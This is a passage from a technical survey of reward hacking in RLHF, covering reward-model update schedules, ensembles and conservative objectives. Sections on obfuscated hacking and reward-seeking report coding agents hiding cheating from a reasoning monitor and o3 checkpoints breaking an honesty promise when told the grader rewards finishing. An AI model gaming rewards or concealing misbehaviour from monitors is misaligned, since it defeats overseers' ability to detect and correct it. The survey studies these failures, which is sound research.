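Every alternating scheme needs a schedule, and a bad one can ruin the loop even if each correction is accurate. Dynalize looks for new habits every five training steps, and Cooper updates its reward model at every step. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the generator trained for 6,000 steps before the reward model first changed.

### Too slow and too fast

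A reward model that changes too rarely gives the generator time to find an exploit and settle on it. How long this takes depends on how far each step moves the generator and how close the nearest exploit is, so a schedule that is safe in one project may not be safe in another. Generators exploited a frozen reward model after about 120 steps in the Cooper experiments and about 300 in those of Chi and colleagues, while *SHIFT* ran for seven epochs without harm from frozen discriminators. If the update comes too late, an over-optimised generator may not recover even with a better reward model.

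Updating too fast is mainly a danger with discriminators. Under the realism reward that Wu and colleagues use, $-\log(1-D)$, two outputs with $D = 0.6$ and $D = 0.7$ receive rewards of 0.92 and 1.20, a difference the generator can learn from. If the discriminator becomes so accurate that it scores the same outputs 0.001 and 0.002, their rewards are also about 0.001 and 0.002, and the difference is negligible next to the task reward. Mao and colleagues and Ma and colleagues use versions of GRPO that divide the scores in each group by their standard deviation. This restores the difference to a normal size, but it magnifies any noise in the discriminator's scores by the same factor.

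A reward model that learns from human comparisons is less exposed to this problem because it still has to rank two bad outputs against each other. The main drawback of updating it faster is that it requires more labels.

Each discriminator update also changes the generator's reward, so the predictions of PPO's value network go out of date. If an update lowers every score by half a point, every output looks worse than predicted until the value network adjusts. In Wu and colleagues' run, it did adjust. It predicted higher scores than in a run without the discriminator, and the difference closely followed the realism reward. GRPO avoids this problem because the scores it compares all come from the same version of the discriminator.

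### Fixed ratios and triggers

| Scheme | What changes | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, first 200 steps | Discriminator | Once per five generator updates |
| Wu and colleagues, after step 200 | Discriminator | When the realism reward has averaged above 1.0 over the last three generator updates |
| Mao and colleagues, DINO | Small classifier on frozen features | Ten steps per generator step |
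| Mao and colleagues, PickScore | Last two layers of the vision network | When generated images outscore the references on average |
| Ma and colleagues | Discriminator | 25 steps alone, then once per iteration |
| Cooper | Reward model | Once per generator step |
| Juneja and colleagues | Process reward model | Five updates, then five for the attacker |
| Dynalize | List of penalties | Review every five generator steps |
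| Wolf and colleagues | Reward model, trained afresh | Once per 6,000 generator steps |

The ratios alone are a poor guide to which side learns faster. Wu and colleagues' discriminator was updated 40 times in the first 200 steps and 27 times in the remaining 800. At eight gradient steps per update, that makes 536 gradient steps, whereas Mao and colleagues' DINO classifier would take 10,000 over the same period. The peak learning rate for Wu and colleagues' discriminator was also 180 times the generator's, whereas PickScore's was one sixtieth of the generator's.

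Mao and colleagues update the discriminator ten times for every generator update, which could make the discriminator too strong for the generator. They don't report trying another ratio, but several features of their design probably helped prevent that imbalance. Only a small classifier in the discriminator is trained, its hinge loss stops separating the two groups of images once they are far enough apart, and the reward is its raw score, which doesn't flatten out near zero as a probability does.

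At the start of training, Ma and colleagues fine-tune the generator on the reference images so that its outputs are harder to tell apart from them. They then train the discriminator alone for 25 steps so that its first scores carry some information. Each generator update includes one reference image for every three generated ones and treats the reference as a perfect output.

A trigger replaces the fixed ratio with a test of whether the reward model has fallen behind. For a single output, the reward exceeds Wu and colleagues' threshold of 1.0 when $D$ is above $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. The average reward can pass 1.0 with a lower average $D$, because the reward rises more steeply as $D$ increases. If half the outputs have $D = 0.87$ and half have $D = 0$, the average reward is just above 1.0 although the average $D$ is below 0.44.

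An optimal discriminator's average realism reward would never reach the threshold of 1.0, because it peaks at $\log 2$, or 0.69, when the generator matches the references. An average above 1.0 therefore means that the generator has changed and the discriminator is out of date. The threshold also prevents discriminator updates when the generator matches the references, since more training could then only teach the discriminator accidental differences.

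Mao and colleagues' trigger has a similar justification. For an optimal discriminator, the gap between the average scores of references and generated images is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[D^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[D^*] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \frac{\big(p_{\text{ref}}(x)-p_{\text{gen}}(x)\big)^2}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

which is never negative. If generated images outscore the references, the discriminator can't be optimal.

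But PickScore starts out as a model of human preferences, so the same sign is harder to interpret. The generator may be exploiting PickScore, the generated images may really be better, or PickScore may be underrating the references, which Mao and colleagues found it often does. The trigger fires in all three cases. It can also miss an exploit that appears in a tenth of the images if the other images score low enough to keep the average down.

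Mao and colleagues say in their supplement that generated images outscored the references throughout training. If those scores came from the PickScore model they were retraining, the trigger's condition always held and the reward model trained continuously. The run would then be no evidence that a trigger works better than a fixed ratio. (The supplement doesn't specify whether the scores came from the original PickScore or the retrained one.)

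Developers can also slow the generator down so that the reward model needs fewer updates. When Mao and colleagues added a KL penalty to training on a fixed PickScore, the score rose from 21.70 to only 21.84, compared with 22.82 without the penalty. They say the method is sensitive to the penalty's strength, so a weaker penalty might have allowed a larger gain.

### Errors that every model shares

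No update schedule helps if nothing in the loop can detect an error. When the generator, the reward model and the judge have learned from similar data, they may all miss the same fault, and every score inside the loop can improve while the outputs get worse. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a related problem when the evaluator is weaker than the generator. The generator may do well on qualities the evaluator can judge reliably and do worse on those it can't.

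In the worked example, if the annotators also preferred C to B, their labels would support C's high score, and the loop would settle on C and appear to have converged. Correcting the error would require evidence from a different source, such as experts with more time, a program that checks answers, or a model with different training data.

Full independence is rarely practical, and a shared origin doesn't always cause visible harm. Ma and colleagues tried a discriminator that began as a copy of the generator, FLUX. In the version that passes gradients to the generator, it gave the best results of the three discriminators they compared, even though it might be expected to share FLUX's blind spots. However, the scores came from automated benchmarks, two of which were learned preference models that have blind spots too.

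### Good outputs with the wrong label

Schemes that use references usually treat every generated output as the worse one. Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which the generated output is really better. A reward model that knew only which output was better would disagree with that share of the labels. Even if it adjusted its confidence to allow for this, its average loss could not fall below

$$-q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q).$$

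The loss is 0.33 when $q$ is 10%, 0.61 at 30%, and 0.69 at 50%, which is no better than guessing. A reward model that recognises each output's source can bring the loss close to zero. So as the generator improves, training increasingly favours recognising the source over judging quality.

Mao and colleagues label all generated images as negatives, and their trigger starts retraining just when those images score well. The low learning rate and frozen layers limit the damage but don't correct the labels.

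The loop is failing when the reward model still easily separates the generator's responses from the references but people no longer prefer the references. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons may also fall, as it did in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* when the reward model trained without human data. Keeping human comparisons in the loss helps. Developers can also have people judge a sample of the pairs, then remove references that people judge worse than the generator's responses.

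### The ceiling set by the references

Once the generator matches the references, an optimal discriminator offers no direction for further improvement. A generator's gain before that point depends partly on where it starts. Ma and colleagues also trained Xomni, a discrete-token image generator, and its UniGenBench score rose from 28.3 to 54.2. That was about twice the gain for FLUX, which started at 51.8.

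The generator may reach its own limits before the references limit it, as FLUX did with legible text. If the realism reward settles near 0.69 during training and an outside measure of quality stops rising, the references are probably the limit. If quality stops rising while the discriminator still tells the two sources apart easily, the generator probably can't produce what the references contain, although a discriminator that relies on irrelevant differences would produce the same pattern.

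Better references, which developers can swap in during training, raise the ceiling, and so does a task reward.

### Exploits that come back

A reward model trained only on recent outputs may lose its earlier corrections, and the generator could then switch back and forth between two exploits forever. Each round would look successful because the latest exploit had disappeared.

Wolf and colleagues pooled the labels from every round, which keeps the old corrections in the data. Wu and colleagues' discriminator instead takes its negative examples from the generator's latest chords. Its training continues from its existing weights, so it probably forgets old exploits gradually, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it will still detect them. Dynalize can forget faster because it drops a penalty after one step without a match, though it can add the penalty again if the behaviour returns.

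Developers can keep an archive of past exploits, pair each with a good answer to the same prompt, and check after every refinement that the reward model still ranks the pairs correctly. They should add some of the pairs to the training data and hold out the rest for this check. Adding examples does not guarantee success. In Dynalize's retraining test, several old behaviours reappeared.

### Exploiting the discriminator

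A discriminator is also a learned reward and has its own errors. Ma and colleagues compared three discriminators in both versions of their method. One version gives the generator only a score. The other passes it gradients, which show how to change each part of an image to raise the score, including in ways that no person would notice.

| Discriminator | UniGenBench, gradients | HPSv3, gradients | UniGenBench, scores | HPSv3, scores |
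|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, image only | 60.65 | 10.28 | 64.23 | 11.30 |
| FLUX, image and prompt | 62.70 | 12.35 | 63.33 | 11.40 |
| Qwen3-VL, image and prompt | 62.17 | 10.82 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

With gradients, DINOv3 did worst on both measures. Ma and colleagues blame its lack of access to the prompt and its smaller capacity, which they think makes its gradients easier to exploit. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it included no large discriminator that saw only the image. With scores alone, the choice of discriminator mattered much less, and the three HPSv3 results differed by only 0.11.

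However, hiding the gradients did not make training stable. The version that used gradients was still improving at step 2,000, long after the version that used scores had collapsed. Ma and colleagues suggest that a single number gives the generator too little guidance to keep its images realistic over a long run.

More capable discriminators and more frequent updates both make exploitation harder. A written rule is more dependable for faults that developers can define exactly, such as the invalid chord sequences.

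### Hacking that becomes harder to see

Each refinement removes only the exploits that the correcting information reveals, so the others survive. Wang and colleagues warn that the generator and reward model may converge on "a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". The loop would then look more successful because its failures had become harder to detect.

Human labels can produce this result even if the generator has no intent to deceive. Suppose annotators prefer a good answer to a blatant exploit 90% of the time, but prefer a more polished exploit to the good answer 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these choices scores the blatant exploit 2.2 points below the good answer and the polished one 0.4 points above it. The generator then shifts to the polished exploit, and collecting more labels from the same annotators doesn't correct the score.

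The survey's clearest evidence comes from Baker and colleagues' work on coding agents. They found that a monitor detected more cheating when it read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk for monitors in general.

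This supports the warning only by analogy, since optimising against a monitor differs from alternating with a reward model that is repeatedly retrained. The retrained reward model might catch a hidden exploit in a later round, if its new data expose the fault. A less visible exploit, such as slight overuse of a particular word, may also be less harmful.

When their monitor detects a hack, Hu and colleagues confine what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters instead of penalising the hack. They remove those parameters after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented hacks that the monitors could not detect.

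### Does a changing reward favour models that track the grader?

A language model can also score well by working out what its grader rewards and producing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and defines it by how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader could be a learned reward model or any other automated scoring process.

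To measure it, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about the grader's preferences, then compared how the copies behaved. The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the work. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the documents grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

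The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework is well suited to studying which traits an alternating loop encourages. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Successive versions of a reward model could provide such diversity, because a strategy has to keep working as the reward changes.

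That extension is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues followed a single o3 run, and comparing its checkpoints can't separate the effect of a changing reward from the effect of longer training.

Suppose a fixed trick scores 1 point in the first round and nothing once the reward model has learned to reject it. A strategy of tracking whatever the current reward model scores highly gets 0.8 in every round, and honest work gets 0.9. The trick scores highest if there is only one round, but after five rounds it has 1 point, compared with 4 for tracking and 4.5 for honest work. So a changing reward should weed out fixed tricks, but it favours tracking over honest work only if the reward model stays wrong in ways the generator can anticipate.

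The generator also needs some way to tell what the current reward model rewards. In most of these loops the prompts look the same before and after a refinement, so the generator has no direct sign that the reward has changed. A capable language model might still reason about what graders usually reward, but the chord and image generators described here don't reason about their graders. If developers restart each round from the original generator, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, they also discard any tendency the generator learned in the previous round to track the grader.

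If this inference is right, the problem would be hard to notice, because a generator that adapted to every correction would make the loop look successful. A direct test would train two copies of the same language model for the same number of steps, one with a frozen reward model and the other with a reward model that is refined during training. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to both copies would show whether the one trained with the refined reward model depended more on its beliefs about the grader.

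### What to measure during training

The reward-model score can't distinguish these failures, but a few extra measurements can.

| Failure | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Updates too slow | Discriminator scores for generated outputs and held-out references | Generated outputs score higher |
| Discriminator too fast | Spread of its scores within each prompt | Spread close to zero |
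| Shared errors | Blind human judgements or program checks | Quality falls while every model's score rises |
| Good outputs labelled bad | Human choices between generated outputs and references | Generated outputs often win |
| Reference ceiling | Realism reward and outside quality | Reward near 0.69 and quality flat |
| Returning exploits | Ranking of archived exploits against good answers | Accuracy drops after a refinement |
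| Exploited discriminator | Scores from a second discriminator with different features | The two increasingly disagree |
| Less visible hacking | Slow expert review of high-scoring outputs | Experts find faults that annotators missed |
| Tracking the grader | Effect of the contrasting documents on saved checkpoints | Effect grows during training |

Developers can choose from several feature networks for the second discriminator. Mao and colleagues found that SigLIP, another vision network, worked in place of DINO, so a team could train with one and test with the other.

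Discriminator accuracy is easy to misread. Wu and colleagues averaged theirs over the eight gradient steps within each update, which they note makes it look higher than it was before the update began. Measuring it before the update, on outputs the discriminator hasn't trained on, gives a better idea of which side is ahead.

Wang and colleagues review automatic signals that need fewer resources and can be tracked throughout training. KL divergence measures how far the generator has moved but not whether its outputs have improved. Evaluator Stress Tests alter an output's formatting and content separately to show which change affects the reward more. Another method checks for a sharp fall in the size of the activations in the generator's final layer, which can mean the generator has begun to ignore the prompt.

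According to the survey, any of these signals can fail once developers use it to guide training. They should therefore not use the outside measure of quality to choose checkpoints either.

Developers should also break that measure down by prompt type. With Ma and colleagues' score-based version, FLUX's average HPSv3 score on a benchmark of twelve subject categories rose from 10.43 to 10.65, but its art score fell from 10.32 to 9.48.

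## Comparison with ensembles of reward models

Developers can train several reward models at the outset and combine their scores, instead of correcting one model during training. Reward models trained from different random seeds make somewhat different errors, so an output that exploits one may get a low score from another. An ensemble needs no new labels and can stay frozen while the generator trains.

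### Three rules for combining scores

The usual rules are the mean of the scores, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Suppose three reward models score three outputs as follows.

| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Divisive exploit | 3.0, 0.4, 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
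| Shared exploit | 2.5, 2.4, 2.6 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.42 |

The shared exploit scores higher than the ordinary answer under all three rules, while the divisive exploit does so only under the mean. In practice, developers multiply the standard deviation by a coefficient. If that coefficient were below about 0.8 here, the divisive exploit would also score higher than the ordinary answer under the rule that uses the standard deviation.

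The minimum and the standard deviation also require the reward models to share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. Adding 5 to all of the second model's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the divisive exploit's minimum becomes 2.0 while the ordinary answer's stays at 0.9, so the exploit ranks higher. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty that pushes the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

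Weight averaging merges several reward models fine-tuned from the same base into one network by averaging their corresponding weights instead of combining their scores. This network takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, but it gives only one score, so it can't show where the original models disagreed.

### The founding experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported the first systematic test on language models. It used the simulated-judge design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter generator. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different seeds, and in most experiments each model had 44 million parameters. In some runs the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among annotators. Their third rule subtracted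 the variance instead of the standard deviation.

With best-of-*n*, ensembles reached a final gold score about 30% higher than the average single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. When the labels were noisy, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, but the other two rules for combining them did not, even when choosing among 12,500 outputs.

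With PPO, taking the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only in combination with a KL penalty. A KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered its gold score considerably.

This simulation probably overstates how well ensembles work. Mislabelling pairs adds noise without biasing the reward models in any particular direction, whereas human annotators may share a preference for, say, longer answers, which every reward model then learns.

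Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human preference data and reached a more negative conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, so they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

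The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 outputs for a prompt, they gave the highest score to different outputs more than half the time.

On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-*n* with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting generator 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. Using the mean score of five models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and using five separately pretrained models raised it to 90%. The rule for combining scores mattered little, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

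Reinforcement learning still produced outputs that every reward model in the ensemble overrated. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training on the ensemble, roughly half of the generator's answers were lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, the generator learned to write short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. They suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

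### Errors that more models can't remove

How much an ensemble helps depends on how similar its members' errors are. Suppose each of $J$ reward models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$. The error of their mean then has variance

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60% of a single model's. Infinitely many would reduce it only to 50%.

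*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this variance, $v$, to bound the damage from optimisation. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, picking the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs instead of the truly best one loses at most $2\sqrt{2v\log n}$ in expected quality. At a correlation of 0.5, an infinite ensemble has half the variance of a single reward model. Squaring $n$ doubles $\log n$, so the ensemble choosing among 10,000 outputs has the same bound as the single model choosing among 100.

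An ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its models share. The shared exploit in the table might have a true quality of 2.5, or it might have a true quality of 0 that all three models overestimate by about 2.5. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, which a frozen ensemble cannot acquire during training.

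*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding more reward models to an ensemble brings a trained generator closer to the one that the gold reward would produce, provided the reward models are unbiased. If they share a bias, the generator converges to the one that their biased average would produce.

Using models from different developers may not provide enough variety either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used four language models from different developers to judge each solution to a mathematics problem. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". This reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but in long runs it kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, declined. One of the four evaluators was the generator itself, so this wasn't a test of four independent judges.

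### Ensembles compared with retraining

Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep retraining the reward model on new feedback. Wolf and colleagues tested one version of this question by combining the reward models from successive rounds, each trained on the 1,000 labels from its round.

With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither the mean nor weight averaging gave a significant gain over the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum improved more than the other options, and by the fourth round they nearly matched pooling all the labels.

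By then, pooling and the ensemble had used the same 4,000 labels. Pooling trained one network on all of them, while the ensemble split them among four networks, and small networks with 1,000 labels each may have been too weak to form a good ensemble. Pooling also requires running only one reward model during generator training.

Another drawback of the mean is that it dilutes errors from earlier rounds without removing them. In the earlier worked example, the initial reward model scores exploit C at 3 and the corrected one scores it at 0. Their mean is 1.5, which still puts C above the harmless output A. The minimum is 0, which preserves the correction even if a later reward model overrates C again. But if any round's reward model underrates a good answer, the minimum also keeps that answer's score low in every later round.

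Developers could still use an ensemble within a round by training several reward models on the pooled labels, so that each one benefits from every correction.

Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM, their method of attacking and retraining a reward model, with two ensembles of reward models. One ensemble used the mean of its members' rewards, and the other subtracted a tuned multiple of their standard deviation from that mean. In the simulated setting, Adv-RM's gold scores matched or exceeded those of both ensembles. With real preference data, its training was the most stable.

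In the paper's tests, the correlation between disagreement and the gold score was only −0.05 among ordinary answers, so a penalty on disagreement would lower scores almost at random. Among the attacker's outputs it was −0.70. (The paper uses one symbol for both the plain gap between two scores and the weighted difference that the attacker maximises, so these figures could describe either.) A disagreement penalty may therefore do little good early in training and become useful only once the generator's outputs are as unusual as the attacker's.

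### What each defence costs

In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, standard training took 224 GPU-hours on A100 chips, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the generator. Adv-RM with two rounds took 672. Each round adds the compute needed to train an attacker, which is about the same as for a generator, and to retrain the reward model.

By those figures, four extra reward models for an ensemble of five would add 128 GPU-hours. Every member must also score every output while the generator trains, which takes more memory and computing. Pretraining each member separately, which gave Eisenstein and colleagues their best ensembles, takes far more computing unless suitable models already exist. The main expense of iterated RLHF is the human labels for each round, which these figures leave out.

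Several ensemble designs use fewer computing resources by sharing most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three small output layers, called heads, on one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and got gold scores similar to those from three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025), in its review of earlier work, reports that ensembles built from LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a shared network, resist reward hacking better than ensembles of simple heads.

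Zhang and colleagues estimate uncertainty from a single 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of an ensemble. In their tests, this estimate was a better signal of over-optimisation than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models.

Ensemble members that share a network probably make more of the same errors, because they rely on the same underlying features. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this loss of variety matters.

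### Using disagreement to choose what to label

An alternating loop can use disagreement within an ensemble to select outputs for labelling, then use the new labels to correct the scores. The near-zero correlation among ordinary answers is less of an obstacle here, because a label is useful if it corrects a wrong ranking, whether or not the answers are bad.

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models and sorted held-out comparisons by how much the five disagreed. The ensemble's average prediction matched the simulated judge 92.0% of the time in the tenth with the least disagreement, but only 59.4% of the time in the tenth with the most. A label from the high-disagreement tenth is therefore about five times as likely to correct an error as one from the low-disagreement tenth.

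*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) builds a training loop on this principle. The current generator writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the response it scores highest. An automatic threshold divides the prompts in each batch by how widely the votes are spread. The judge labels a pair of responses where the spread is wide, and the ensemble labels the pair where the votes mostly agree. The generator trains on both kinds of label, but the reward models train only on the judge's, because learning from their own predictions could gradually corrupt them.

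The table compares AERO with online DPO and SEA. Online DPO has the judge label every prompt. SEA is an earlier method that mixes the two kinds of label but doesn't use disagreement to choose the prompts. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model to score answers and adjusts for their length.

| Method | Judge labels, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Win rate | Judge labels, Llama-3-8B | Win rate |
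|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 64,000 | 12.9% | 38,400 | 40.5% |
| SEA | 45,300 | 14.2% | 27,300 | 44.4% |
| AERO | 31,500 | 15.3% | 18,300 | 44.4% |

On Llama-3.2-1B, no method was clearly best on this benchmark, though AERO again used the fewest labels. A control experiment on that model gives the best evidence that selecting prompts by disagreement helps. When Singhal and colleagues instead chose the same share of prompts at random to send to the judge, the average win rate against the starting model was lower at every label budget they could compare. The judge was a fixed reward model, so these experiments don't show how well the method works with inconsistent human labels.

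Earlier evidence was less encouraging. Afrin and Shihab recount a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that their reward models were too alike because they shared a pretrained base. Disagreement may also have been more informative in AERO because it chooses from the outputs of a generator in training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagree more about such outputs.

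The same idea works for units smaller than whole answers. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses an ensemble of heads to find solutions whose steps the ensemble can't classify confidently, and a reasoning model then labels only those solutions. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses heads on a frozen language model to decide which responses to label.

Disagreement within the ensemble can also guide an attacker, as it does in Adv-RM. Formenti and colleagues train two language models for this purpose. One writes a response, and the other writes an alternative that makes the ensemble disagree as much as possible about which is better. The first learns to write responses that make it hard for the second to cause disagreement.

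After training, 9.6% of the pair's comparisons both showed high disagreement and reversed the judge's preference, up from 4.4% before. But labels usually cost more than generated text, and training seems to have reduced the number of errors found per label. Roughly 44% of the untrained pair's high-disagreement comparisons were errors (4.4% out of about 10%), compared with about 30% for the trained pair. The trained pair may still find errors that ordinary sampling would miss. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether retraining on these errors improves the preference models.

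Disagreement among the reward models might also help developers time the rounds. When Coste and colleagues trained a generator on the mean of an ensemble with noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble's members grew about two and a half times during the run. Developers could start a new round of labelling when they see such a rise.

None of these uses would catch the shared exploit. In AERO, if every reward model overrated a response, they would all vote for it, so the prompt would never reach the judge. The ensemble would label the exploit as the preferred response, and the generator would train on it. Developers who use disagreement to choose which outputs to label should therefore reserve part of the labelling budget for high-scoring outputs that the reward models agree on.

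## Comparison with conservative objectives

Developers can also leave the reward model's errors uncorrected and train the generator not to depend on them. A conservative, or pessimistic, objective scores an output at the lowest reward consistent with the data, which can be far below the reward model's estimate. In the worked example, it would lower C's score just because annotators never saw C.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) put this idea into one formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. Their reward model gives a probability distribution $p$ over the rewards an output might deserve, and the generator trains on

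$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{r\sim p}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means more caution. Suppose C's reward is equally likely to be 3 or 0. A very large $\tau$ gives the mean, 1.5. With $\tau = 1$ the value is 0.64, and as $\tau$ approaches zero it falls to the worst case, 0. Output B, whose reward is certain to be 2, stays at 2 throughout. (The usual rules for combining an ensemble's scores are limits or approximations of this formula.)

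The alternative to lowering the reward in this way is to leave it unchanged and limit how far the generator can move.

### Limiting the generator with a KL penalty

The KL penalty is the most common conservative method and takes the least compute, because it needs no estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. It uses distance from the starting generator as a crude substitute. If the starting generator produced B and C equally often, the penalty is the same for moving to C as for moving to B, although annotators have judged only B.

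The penalty also does little to keep outputs varied. It averages over the current generator's outputs, so it is large when the generator produces something that used to be rare and small when the generator stops producing something. A generator that drops half of its equally likely outputs diverges by only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes the failure of ordinary penalties to this asymmetry. In its tests, ordinary penalties did not stop over-optimisation, while a coefficient of 1.0 penalised good and bad changes alike.

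Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) proved in *Sail into the Headwind* that training can make a generator more likely to produce a bad output even when it stays close to its starting point. In their counterexample, which has three possible outputs, the data cover the best one well, but a poor one appears in a single comparison and wins it by luck. Such wins are common under the Bradley-Terry model unless the two outputs differ greatly in quality. DPO and several related methods then shift probability to the poor output. With a probability of at least 10%, the trained generator falls short of the best available one by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the size of the dataset. They also proved the reverse failure, in which a good output that annotators rarely saw loses by luck and training makes the generator worse.

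These proofs allow the preference data to come from other models. If the compared outputs came from the starting generator, the outputs it produces most often are also common in the data, so distance from that generator becomes a better guide to uncertainty.

Even when the KL penalty works, it slows training, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They add that some recent developers have dropped it for rewards based on fixed rules. They propose penalising the size of the training gradient instead, to keep the generator away from sharp peaks in the reward. If true quality changes smoothly between similar outputs, a score that jumps between them must be wrong somewhere. The gradient penalty worked better than a KL penalty across their language-model experiments, but they don't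 show that it keeps the generator out of regions where the score is smooth and still wrong.

They also found that periodically resetting the penalty's reference point to the current generator leads to flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate. This may help explain why, in the earlier experiments on reweighting old comparisons, about two-thirds of the gain came from measuring divergence from the latest generator.

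### From a pessimistic game to a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward. Their reward model chooses the scores that make the generator look worst, but it pays a price for contradicting the preference data:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{base}}[r(x,y)]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

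The difference between the two averages is the generator's advantage over a baseline. The objective subtracts a baseline because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the labelled comparisons, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the advantage relative to that loss.

This looks like another game between two networks, but it reduces to a single loss in three steps:

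1. Swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. This gives the same solution if the set of possible reward models is compact and the objective is convex, or close enough to convex, over that set.
2. Solve for the generator. For a fixed $r$, the best one is $\pi_r = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\lambda}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The bracket in the objective then equals $\lambda\log Z - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r]$.
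3. Write the reward in terms of that generator, as $r = \lambda\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\log Z$, and substitute. The $\log Z$ terms cancel in the bracket, and they cancel in $\mathcal{L}$ because it depends only on differences between scores.

Apart from a constant, what remains is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\; \eta\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{base}}\big[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\big] \;+\; \mathcal{L}\Big(\lambda\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big).$$

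Liu and colleagues call their method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). The first term of its objective is an ordinary supervised loss on the baseline's responses, for which they use the preferred responses in the dataset. The second term is the DPO loss.

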